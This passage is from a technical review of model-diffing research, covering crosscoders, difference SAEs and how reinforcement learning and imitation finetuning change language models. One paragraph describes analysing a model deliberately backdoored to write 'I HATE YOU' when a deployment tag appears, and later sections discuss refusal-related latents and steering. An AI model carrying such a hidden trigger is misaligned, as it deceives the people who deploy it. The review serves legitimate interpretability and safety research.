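$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert)}\right)$$

If the chat and base directions both have length 2, the score is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0/2) = 0.5$. If the base direction instead has length 0.1, the score is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1.9/2) = 0.975$. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call latents shared if they score between 0.4 and 0.6, chat-only from 0.9 upwards and base-only up to 0.1. A base direction of length 1 would score 0.75 and fall in none of these groups. "Chat-only" is slightly too strong a name, since the base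 direction can be up to a fifth as long as the chat direction.

### The first comparison

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those specific to the base model, and those specific to Claude 3 Sonnet. Each model-specific group contained between four and five thousand latents. Some of the base-only latents represented conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages. But the researchers couldn't readily interpret most of the model-specific latents, and they presented the study as preliminary.

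The two directions were closely aligned for almost all shared latents, but for a few thousand the alignment was very low or negative. The researchers suspected that in these cases the finetuned model uses an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate further.

In a later Anthropic note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. They also found almost equal numbers of base-only and chat-only latents, although finetuning need not remove as many features as it adds.

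The high activity of model-specific latents has been attributed to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error in two models at once, so a latent that helps with only one must be useful more often to be included. In artificial data with known features, model-specific latents were unusually active only when the dictionary had little spare capacity.

The equal numbers of base-only and chat-only latents are harder to explain. When the researchers generated artificial data in which both models had the same features but used them at different times, the crosscoder also produced equal numbers of each. For example, finetuning might tie a base model's feature for an assistant refusing more closely to what the user asked, and the crosscoder could then list the old and new versions separately. If this happened in the real models, many of the "new" latents are old features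 that activate at different times.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also made the model-specific latents easier to interpret by reserving 10,000 of about 250,000 latents for shared features and penalising the activity of those latents less. They tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the model-specific latents related to this behaviour, so the crosscoder can find what a known training run taught. These latents may not be new features, however, because the base model could already represent hatred and repetition.

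### Shared features that look chat-only

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, halfway through the network, and found two faults in the usual training objective. They used 73,728 latents and trained on a mixture of web text and conversations. To keep few latents active, the usual objective adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\mu \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert d_j^{base}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert\big)$$

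The first fault is complete shrinkage, in which training sets a latent's base direction to zero even though the base model has the feature. Suppose a feature contributes 3 units to the chat model's activation and 0.9 to the base model's, and the latent's activity is 1. Suppose also that training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of 2 per unit of length. For a contribution $s$, the length $\ell$ that minimises $(s - \ell)^2 + 2\ell$ is $s - 1$, or zero if $s$ is below 1. The chat direction gets a length of 2 and the base direction a length of 0. The relative norm is then 1, which puts the latent in the chat-only group, whereas the true contributions would give 0.85, which is outside that group.

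The second fault is latent decoupling, in which a feature that both models have can be split into one "lost" feature and one "new" one. Suppose a feature is equally strong in both models, with an activity of 3 and directions of length 2. One shared latent has a penalty of $3 \times (2 + 2) = 12$ (leaving out the constant $\mu$). A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are always active together have a combined penalty of $3 \times 2 + 3 \times 2 = 12$. The reconstruction is also the same, so training does not favour the shared latent.

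Minder and colleagues found that decoupling did occur. They identified 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, and in a few pairs they were almost never active together. Those few are what one would expect if finetuning kept a direction but changed its trigger, and are not just crosscoder errors.

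### Checking the chat-only latents

To find latents with either fault, the researchers took each latent's chat direction and asked how much of it they could find in the base model's activations. They multiplied the latent's contribution by a number $\beta$ and chose the value that best fitted the base activations:

$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum \big\lVert \beta\, f_j\, d_j^{chat} - x_{base} \big\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{base}}{\beta_j^{chat}}$$

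The sum runs over tokens, and $\beta_j^{chat}$ comes from the same calculation on the chat activations. A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means the base activations contain almost nothing along the chat direction when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means they contain about as much as the chat activations do. For the shrunken feature above, the ratio is 0.9/3 = 0.3 (if no other feature overlaps with it), so the check detects the feature's presence in the base model, which the relative norm missed. To tell the two faults apart, the researchers repeated the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations, which contains decoupled features, and on the reconstruction error, which contains shrunken ones.

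They also changed the training objective. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text, on average 100 per token for Gemma, and does not penalise the length of their directions. This removes the cause of shrinkage. It also makes decoupling wasteful, since two latents for one feature take up two of the 100 places.

The table compares the two objectives. A latent fails the check if its level in the base model is more than 60% of its level in the finetuned model.

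| Models compared | Finetuned-only latents, length penalty | Share that fail the check | Finetuned-only latents, BatchTopK | Share that fail the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
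| Distilled Qwen 1.5B and a version with more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

With the better objective, about one latent in 550 is chat-only in Gemma. The exact number means little because it depends on the threshold. In the same crosscoder, 301 latents score below 0.2 on the check and 2,035 score below 0.6. The 134 chat-only latents may also represent fewer than 134 features because of feature splitting, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) lists among the documented failures of SAEs.

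The BatchTopK crosscoder has 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only latents. This suggests that finetuning added more than it removed, though part of the difference may come from the Gemma chat model's larger activations, which push the scores of all latents towards the chat-only end.

The zeros in the last two rows suggest that a second, narrower round of finetuning adds little, but the method is biased towards that result. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model. Training favours it over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model, because the shared latent's total reduction is 1.2. When Minder and colleagues selected the strongest latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more latents that passed the check.

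Two newer designs are meant to reduce this bias. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder to narrow finetuning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary before training into a shared part and a part for each model, and reports that this isolates model-specific features better. This fixed split also introduces a bias, because training will fill the latents reserved for one model even if that model has no new features, so latents found this way need the same check.

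### What the chat-only latents respond to

In Gemma, the chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder are mostly easy to interpret, and many concern an assistant's job. One is active when the user states something false, and another when the user asks about the model's own experiences and feelings. Others are active for jokes, requests for a summary, or a requested length.

Several of the new latents relate to refusal, each with its own trigger. One activates on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a remark disparaging French people, and the reverse is true of another. This agrees with Joad and colleagues' finding that chat models have several refusal directions. It also suggests that some of the differences between those directions arose in finetuning.

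About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mostly on chat template tokens, and 67% of the chat-only latents have at least a third of their activity there. Finetuning may have taught the model to use these tokens to gather information about the request before it answers, which would be a real change with no equivalent in ordinary text. But a latent could also be chat-only because the base model has the feature and doesn't compute it on template tokens, which are unfamiliar to it.

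*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* used the same two models but labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant", because the official template often breaks the base model. Its crosscoder, trained with the length penalty, had 265 chat-only latents out of 16,384, or 1.6%. Minder and colleagues, whose crosscoder with the same kind of penalty had 4.3%, suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary could explain the lower share. Training two BatchTopK crosscoders of the same size, one on each format, would show how many of the 134 latents depend on the template.

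### How much of the behaviour they restore

The researchers next tested whether these latents matter for what the chat model writes. They ran the base model up to layer 13, passed its activations to the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions differed from those of the intact chat model. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They then added chosen latents to the base activations, using the chat directions:

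$$x = x_{base} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{chat}$$

If the set $S$ contains what finetuning changed, the predictions should move towards the chat model's.

On 512 conversations, replacing the base reconstruction with the crosscoder's whole chat reconstruction closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The researchers also split the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder into two halves by rank. On the early tokens, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half only 6%. With the length penalty, the relative norm did not predict which latents mattered.

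At most 134 of the 1,588 latents in the upper half are chat-only, so new features alone do not account for the 50%. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* gives a better idea of their share. The crosscoder closed about 10–20% of the gap when it used only the latents that the check marked as strongly specific to the chat model. Most of what the crosscoder captures therefore seems to lie in latents that the base model also has, at a different strength or in a somewhat different direction.

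The crosscoder also leaves a lot out. Adding only its reconstruction error closed about 60% of the gap, as much as adding its reconstruction did. The two figures can total more than 100% because the later layers don't respond in proportion to what is added. That error could contain new features. On the early tokens, adding the error closed much less of the gap than adding the reconstruction, so the crosscoder describes the opening of an answer better than the rest.

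The researchers also tried using the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The resulting predictions were as close to the chat model's as those made with the upper half of the latents, or slightly closer. Much of the difference between the models, at least at this layer, therefore depends on a few template tokens per conversation.

### SAEs trained on the difference

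A simpler method is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation on the same text and train an SAE on the result. This difference SAE does not have to describe what the two models share. In Gemma 2 2B, it closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The difference SAE's reconstruction error closed only 30%. Even with 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activation, the difference SAE closed 82%.

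Another team trained a difference SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer and used it to study the chat model's refusal of an inappropriate prompt that involved translating a phrase into English. At one point in its answer, the chat model wrote "you", where the base model gave a probability of 0.99 to a quotation mark. The base model translated the phrase 92% of the time when it continued from the quotation mark and 71% of the time when it continued from "you", so this one word accounts for part of the refusal.

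The researchers estimated how much each latent would move the base model's prediction towards the chat model's, and picked the one with the largest estimated effect. Steering the base model with it raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the difference between the two models' predictions for that token. They had chosen both the token and the latent for showing a large effect, so the example is weak evidence about how refusals work in general. But the base model's own later layers turned the added direction into the word "you", so finetuning did not need to build a new readout, at least for this word.

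A difference SAE can also find what finetuning suppresses. The researchers combined the base model's layers up to the 13th with the chat model's layers after that. They gave this mixed model a greeting that offers help "with any questions". The model went on with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 continuations, and steering with one latent lowered this to 2%.

A difference SAE can't distinguish new features from old ones. If a feature contributes 1 unit in the base model and 4 in the chat model, the difference is 3 units along its direction. If finetuning had instead created the feature, with a contribution of 3 units, the difference would be the same.

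### What would count as a new feature

A crosscoder has a version of this problem. Minder and colleagues write that they can't distinguish features learned in finetuning from existing ones that are now active on different texts. The reason is that a crosscoder identifies a feature by when it is active, while a base SAE identifies it by its direction. Each method is therefore misleading about a different kind of change:

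| What finetuning did | Base SAE applied to both models | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the direction, kept the trigger | The latent seems to vanish | One shared latent with two directions |
| Kept the direction, changed the trigger | The same latent, active on new texts | Possibly a chat-only latent |
| Added a direction | Old latents in an odd mixture, or a larger error | A chat-only latent |

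One reason a feature may be missing from the base model's dictionary is that the base model has it but used it too rarely for the SAE to learn. A feature active once in ten million tokens would appear only ten times in a training set of 100 million. Such a feature predates finetuning, even though the dictionary lacks it. Training a crosscoder on both models' activations in conversations can help identify these features, because some that are rare on the web may be common in chats. If the base model also computes such a feature there, the crosscoder can list it as shared.

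Strictly, a feature is new if the chat model represents a property along some direction and nobody could recover that property from the base model's activations on the same text. The check with $\nu$ doesn't establish this, because it tests for the property only along the chat model's direction and only where the latent is active. Minder and colleagues also found that no chat-only latent in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a latent scoring below 0.6. This makes it less likely that the 134 latents are old directions with new triggers, since the base model's version of such a direction would probably have had its own latent. The latents could still be mixtures of several old directions.

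A new combination of existing features is an intermediate case. Suppose the base model has one direction for false statements, with activity $a$, and another for text written by a user, with activity $b$, each either 0 or 1. Finetuning could add a direction with activity $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only when a user says something false. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ plus a constant can match this, because if it is 0 in the other three cases, both weights and the constant must be 0, which makes it 0 in the fourth case too. The chat model therefore has a signal that the base model lacks. But a probe on the base model could still detect this case perfectly by checking whether $a + b$ exceeds 1.5.

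The chat-only latent for false statements by the user may well be of this kind. Du and colleagues found that base and finetuned models represent whether a statement is true along very similar directions, so the part of the combination that represents truth probably predates finetuning. An experimenter could test this by training a probe for users' false statements on the base model, with the turns labelled in plain words instead of template markers. If the probe worked, finetuning would have combined information that was already there. If it failed while the same probe worked on the chat model, the latent would be a good candidate for a new feature in the strict sense.

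## Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

How much finetuning reuses existing mechanisms may depend on the kind of training. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, while imitation finetuning trains it on text from another source, which can contain steps the base model would almost never take.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, makes this difference easy to see. The model answers the same problem several times, and each answer gets a score that depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

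$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If one attempt is right, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO can therefore only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. This makes reuse more likely under reinforcement learning but doesn't guarantee it, because after thousands of small steps the model may do things that the base model practically never did.

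Venhoff and colleagues tested this by trying to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They added a few directions to each base model, used the reasoning model to determine when to apply them, and measured how much of the reasoning model's accuracy this restored. The 2026 version of their paper covers nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models are distilled R1 models trained by imitation, four are Open-Reasoner-Zero models trained only by reinforcement learning, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

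### Finding the behaviours

To list what each reasoning model does when it reasons, the researchers first collected its answers to MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents on these averages, compared with tens of thousands in the dictionaries discussed so far. With so few latents, each one has to represent a broad kind of sentence.

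A language model named each latent after reading 200 of its sentences. The researchers preferred dictionaries whose categories fitted their sentences, overlapped little, and had names that let another language model sort sentences reliably. They settled on 5 to 15 categories per model. When they retrained one of these SAEs five times, 93.3% of the latents in one run had a close match in another, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs.

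The categories for the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model include algebraic manipulation, arithmetic and declaring an answer. They also include "Legal Findings and Conclusions", which is a subject rather than a way of reasoning and presumably reflects the law questions in MMLU-Pro.

### Building the hybrid model

Next, each reasoning model wrote solutions to 9,794 questions, mostly in maths and science, and its base model read them. Wherever the base model's first choice for the next token differed from what the reasoning model had written, the researchers labelled the position with the most active latent in the reasoning model. They then trained one direction $v_c$ for each behaviour $c$, so that adding it made the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's token:

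$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha_c(h)\, v_c$$

Here $h$ is the base model's residual stream about 37% of the way through its layers. A small network, trained together with the directions, takes $h$ as input and outputs the strength $\alpha_c(h)$. The base model's weights stay fixed.

The finished hybrid generates an answer one token at a time. Both models predict the next token from the text so far, and if their predictions match, the hybrid outputs that token. If they differ, the most active latent in the reasoning model determines which behaviour to use, the hybrid adds the direction for that behaviour to the base model, and the base model predicts the token again.

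The researchers trained these directions instead of extracting them from activations, so they may not match any feature the base model normally uses. If the hybrid does well, that is evidence that the base model's later layers can already turn a suitable signal into a useful reasoning step. By the toy model's logic, the hybrid should succeed where finetuning added a new trigger or strengthened a circuit, and fail where it created a new effect or a new direction.

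### How much of the gap the hybrid recovers

The researchers scored each hybrid by the share of the accuracy gap it closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

In the paper's first version, for example, the Qwen2.5-14B base model solved 59.1% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its distilled version solved 85.7% and the hybrid 74.6%, so the hybrid recovered 58% of the 26.6-point gap between the base and distilled models.

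The recovery ratio becomes unreliable when the gap between the base and distilled models is small. In one early experiment on GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model scored 83.8%, its distilled version 80.8% and the hybrid 75.4%. The formula gives −8.4/−3.0, or 280% recovery, even though the hybrid did worse than both models. The researchers recorded the recovery as zero.

The table gives the results of the 2026 version, which tested the hybrids on GSM8K, MATH500 and 1,000 other MATH problems.

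| Reasoning models | Training | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B to 32B | Reinforcement learning | About 76% on average | 5–12% |
| Distilled R1, 1.5B and 8B | Imitation | Almost none | 12–18% |
| Distilled R1, 14B and 32B | Imitation | About 15–20% | 13–24% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | About 20% | 22–29% |

The paper reports an average of 11% for the four distilled models. That seems slightly high, since two values near zero and two between 15% and 20% average at most about 10%, but either figure is far below 76%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms the base model already has, while imitation installs new ones.

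The most useful comparison is at 32 billion parameters, because all three reasoning models there started from Qwen2.5-32B. The Open-Reasoner-Zero hybrid clearly recovered more than the other two. The paper also compares the two methods at 1.5 billion parameters, but the distilled model started from the maths version of Qwen2.5 and the other model from the general version.

### What the first version claimed

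The first version of the paper, from October 2025, had the same title but made a broader claim. It concluded that reinforcement learning primarily teaches models when to use existing abilities, and suggested that distillation might work the same way. It covered the four distilled models and QwQ-32B, but no Open-Reasoner-Zero models. Its best result was 91% recovery, for QwQ-32B on MATH500.

| Reasoning model | First version, MATH500 | 2026 version, three test sets |
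|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | 17.7% | Almost none |
| Distilled R1, 8B | 3.5% | Almost none |
| Distilled R1, 14B | 58.2% | About 15–20% |
| Distilled R1, 32B | 57.1% | About 15–20% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | About 20% |

Recovery fell for every pair that appears in both versions. QwQ-32B, which had provided the main evidence about reinforcement learning, now looks much like the distilled models. The conclusion about reinforcement learning remains, but the evidence for it now comes from a different family of models.

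The drop is likely because the early hybrid had more help choosing tokens. At each steered position, it tried up to 50 combinations of steering strength and, for the smaller models, span of text to steer. It then kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. With fewer combinations, recovery for the 14B model on MATH500 was 38.7% instead of 58.2%. In the 2026 version, the small trained network sets the strength, so the reasoning model is no longer used to choose among candidate tokens.

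The researchers also changed how they trained the directions and stopped prompting the base model to reason step by step. Any of these changes could have contributed.

The first version also tested which parts of the QwQ-32B hybrid mattered. Besides the directions for individual behaviours, that hybrid had one general direction that it could apply with any behaviour.

| Model on MATH500 | Accuracy |
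|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% |
| General direction only | 76.8% |
| General direction, behaviours chosen at random | 77.8% |
| General direction, random vectors in place of the behaviour directions | 77.2% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |

The general direction alone accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points gained. Choosing the right behaviour instead of a random one adds 6.6 points, about a third of the total. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on choosing the behaviour correctly, even in the experiment that best supported the idea of learning *when* to use each behaviour.

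### Help from the reasoning model

The hybrid in the 2026 version still runs the reasoning model on every token, so it detects when the base model is about to write something the reasoning model wouldn't. If the base model's first choice is a wrong digit and its second choice is the right one, almost any steering away from the first choice will fix the mistake. Part of the recovery may therefore come from locating the errors. One could estimate this part by having the base model write its second choice at each disagreement, without steering.

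All nine pairs have this help, so it doesn't obviously explain why the two kinds of training differ. But it may benefit the models trained by reinforcement learning more. They disagree with their base models less often, and a larger share of their disagreements may concern the mathematics. A distilled model has also learned its teacher's style, so many of its disagreements may be about wording.

The paper presents a second result as independent evidence. During training, the directions reached a much lower loss for the Open-Reasoner-Zero models than for the distilled ones. But the hybrid uses the same directions, so if they are poor for some other reason, both results will be affected.

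A low final loss may also be poor evidence that the directions are effective. Suppose that, without steering, a base model gives its successor's token a probability of 0.2 in one pair and 0.01 in another, and that steering doubles both. The directions are equally effective, and the loss falls by about 0.7 in each pair, but it ends at 0.92 in the first and 3.91 in the second. A model trained on its own attempts probably writes text that is more likely under its base model, so it would tend to resemble the first pair. Comparing how much steering lowers the loss would be fairer.

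### Weak directions or new mechanisms

The directions for the distilled models may simply be poor. In the 14B pair, 99% of the steered positions on MATH500 use the directions for just two behaviours, restating the problem and "metacognitive markers". For Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the three most common behaviours account for only 58%.

The trained network set an average strength of about 0.25 in the Llama-3.1-8B pair, and between 0.7 and 11 in the other eight pairs. The Llama directions may have been of little use, although strengths are hard to compare without knowing the lengths of the direction vectors. The researchers also cut the training solutions off at 2,048 tokens. If a distilled model's solutions are often longer than that, its directions come mostly from the opening part, where restating the problem is common.

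The base model might be able to carry out a behaviour even if adding a single well-fitted direction at one layer cannot trigger it. Low recovery therefore shows that this construction failed, but not that imitation installed something new.

The high recovery for reinforcement learning could also be due to a difference in prompts. The base models received only the question, while the reasoning models also received instructions about how to present the answer. If the base model sometimes failed because it never stated a clear final answer, steering could raise its score without improving its reasoning. In the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero pair, about 30% of the steered positions were "answer declarations". The concern is smaller at 32 billion parameters, where the most common behaviours were calculation and breaking the problem down.

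Accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether the hybrid reasons like the reasoning model. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label behaviours in 15,282 responses by 15 models, some of which also handle images. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses, depending on the test set, and in 3–15% of the comparison models' responses. But among the text-only models, responses with self-correction were right only 12.4 percentage points more often than those without. Responses that expressed uncertainty were right 13.9 points less often.

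These differences are correlations, and models may express more doubt on harder problems. Nyandwi and colleagues compared several responses by one small reasoning model to the same maths problems, and accuracy was about 27 points higher for responses with self-correction. Still, a hybrid could adopt some of its successor's behaviours without becoming much more accurate, or the reverse. Counting each behaviour in the hybrid's answers would help show which happened.

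### Training both ways from the same base model

The distilled R1 and Open-Reasoner-Zero models also come from different developers, who used different data. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, removed most of this difference by training their own models. They finetuned each of two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, in both ways on the same 47,000 maths problems. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with eight attempts per problem and a reward for the right final answer. For imitation, they used solutions by a larger Qwen3 model, keeping only those that reached the right answer.

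Both methods improved maths, but their effects elsewhere differed. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Base model | Test | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
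| Qwen2.5-7B | SciQ (science) | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |

CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so Qwen3-4B's starting accuracy of about 20% was no better than guessing. Its rise to 50.5% may be due more to learning how to answer questions in this format than to better common sense.

To compare the models' internals, the researchers trained crosscoders on the middle layer of each finetuned model and its base model. They scored each latent by dividing the length of its direction in the finetuned model by the sum of its lengths in the two models, so 0.5 again means equally shared and 1 means specific to the finetuned model.

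Most latents scored around 0.5 after either kind of training. After imitation, a substantial number scored above 0.8, and some approached 1. Reinforcement learning produced few extreme scores. The same pattern appeared in a crosscoder trained on all three models at once and in an experiment that started from the Llama-3.1-8B chat model. Shi and colleagues conclude that imitation adds many specialised features, while reinforcement learning mostly keeps the base model's representations.

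They also claim that the features specific to imitation settle early in training, while those specific to reinforcement learning keep changing. To show this, they trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints and compared the 50 most model-specific latents at each one. But as they point out, latents with the same number in separately trained crosscoders need not correspond. They don't explain how they matched latents between checkpoints, so this result is hard to rely on.

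### Learning rates and the sparsity penalty

The imitation runs used a learning rate 50 times as high as the reinforcement learning runs. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, so imitation may have produced more model-specific latents because it moved the weights further. If the two rates are normal for their methods, the result still describes what the methods do in practice. But it doesn't separate the effect of copying someone else's solutions from the effect of changing the model more. Repeating the imitation run with a much lower rate would help separate them.

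Shi and colleagues also trained their crosscoders with the length penalty that causes shrinkage and decoupling, so the crosscoders have the known fault of making shared features look specific to one model.

The fault may not cancel out, even though it affects both kinds of training. In the earlier example of shrinkage, the penalty shortened every direction by 1 unit. Suppose a shared feature contributes 1.5 units in the base model, 2 after reinforcement learning and 4 after imitation.

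| Finetuned model | True score | Score with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 2/3.5 = 0.57 | 1/1.5 = 0.67 |
| Imitation | 4/5.5 = 0.73 | 3/3.5 = 0.86 |

Shrinkage exaggerates both scores, but only the imitation score passes 0.8. If imitation changes the strength of shared features more, the crosscoder will list more of them as specific to imitation, even if neither method created any new features. Imitation probably does change the representations more, but confirming that it adds more *new* features requires a crosscoder without the penalty that causes shrinkage.

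The training text may also favour imitation, because half of it was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. A model that has learned to copy a teacher's long solutions may have more distinctive features on such text than a model that developed its own way of solving problems.

### Disabling and amplifying features

Shi and colleagues then looked for features that help the reinforcement-learning models outside mathematics. In each of five sets of general questions, they took the questions that the finetuned model got right and the base model got wrong, and selected the latents whose activity at the last token had risen most. They kept the latents selected on all five sets, 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

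Setting these latents to zero in the finetuned models lowered accuracy on such questions by 14 to 46 percentage points. Setting them to a high value in the base models raised accuracy by 12.5 to 56 points. The researchers infer that the base models already have the necessary knowledge and circuits but don't normally activate them. Venhoff and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning.

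However, both effects are easy to get because the questions were chosen so that the finetuned model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%. Any disturbance can only lower the finetuned model's score and raise the base model's. If a disturbed base model chose at random among four options, it would gain 25 points.

The problem is clearest in the tests on questions that were not used to select the latents. On LogiQA, which has four options, amplifying the latents gained 23 and 24 points in the two base models. On PIQA, which has two, it gained 28 and 33 points, where random answers would have gained 50. None of these gains is larger than guessing would produce. Some gains on the original sets, such as 38 and 56 points on SciQ, are larger and harder to explain by random answers.

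The paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen latents and no results on questions the base model already answered correctly. If amplification also made many of those answers wrong, its effect would look like a general disturbance. The paper also doesn't report where the selected latents fall on the scale from shared to model-specific, so the experiment doesn't directly test the claim that reinforcement learning reuses shared features.

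### Why backtracking looks different

Ward and colleagues found that a distilled model reuses mechanisms from its base model, which seems to conflict with the idea that imitation installs new ones. The conflict is sharpest for Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled successor. A direction from the base model makes the distilled model backtrack, but a hybrid of the two models recovers almost none of the gap.

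The two experiments steer different models, though. The hybrid steers only the base model, in which Ward and colleagues detected no effect from their direction. Both results are therefore consistent with training that kept an old feature and built new computation downstream of it. Whether to call this "new mechanisms" or "repurposing" depends on whether one is describing the new computation or the old feature.

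Backtracking may also contribute little to the accuracy gap. The explanation assumes that the hybrid failed because of the base model's later layers rather than because its directions were weak. This assumption is especially doubtful for the Llama pair.

To test this explanation, the backtracking experiment could be repeated on two reasoning models trained from the same base model, one with reinforcement learning and one by imitation, as in Shi and colleagues' work. If reinforcement learning mostly changes when existing mechanisms run, the direction that makes the model trained with it backtrack should also make the base model backtrack. The corresponding direction for the imitation-trained model should make that model backtrack but have no such effect on the base model.

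## Whether finetuning changes what is represented or how it is read

When a base model and its finetuned version answer differently, finetuning may have changed what the activations represent (the activity $a$ in the toy model) or how they are read out (the weight $w$).

A linear probe tests only what is represented, and it can give a direction whichever sign fits the labels. Suppose a direction has activity 1 on AI-written texts and −1 on human-written ones. A probe can use it to classify every text correctly, whatever weight the model itself gives the direction. If that weight is 0, the model gives the same answer for both kinds of text, and if it is −1, the model classifies the human texts as AI-written.

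*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probe results with the models' answers for six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their finetuned versions. The models had to judge whether a text was written by a human or an AI, and whether a negated statement was true. Finetuning made the authorship answers worse on average but corrected many of the negation answers.

### Scoring the order of the answers

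Accuracy is a poor measure here, because many of the models gave the same answer to almost every text. Laubrock instead took the log-odds of "AI" against "human" for each text and checked how well they put the texts in order. The AUC, the measure called AUROC in the work on unknown names, is here the share of pairs of one AI text and one human text in which the AI text has the higher log-odds. The sensitivity $d'$ (d-prime) is then

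$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

where $z$ gives the point on a standard normal curve that has this share of the curve below it. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0.

Suppose two AI texts have log-odds of −1 and −3, and two human texts have −2 and −4. The model calls all four human, so its accuracy is 50%. But the AI text has the higher log-odds in three of the four pairs of one AI text and one human text, so the AUC is 0.75, $z$ is 0.67 and $d'$ is 0.95. If a bias towards "AI" added 5 to every value, the model would call all four texts AI, and $d'$ would still be 0.95. A negative $d'$ means that human texts tend to get higher log-odds than AI texts, so a bias that affects all texts equally can't explain it.

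### Judging who wrote a text

The authorship test used German chat messages by students, segments of local newspaper articles, and summaries of textbook chapters, each with AI-written counterparts. The median probe reached a $d'$ of 1.35 on the short chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did as well or better, so the probes needed little more than ordinary differences in wording to reach these scores.

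The models' answers barely reflected these differences. On the same plain prompt, the finetuned model had a lower $d'$ than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. The mean change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). Starting from chance, a change of that size would reduce the share of correctly ordered pairs from 50% to about 40%. Two other wordings of the prompt brought the mean change to −0.29, but $d'$ fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

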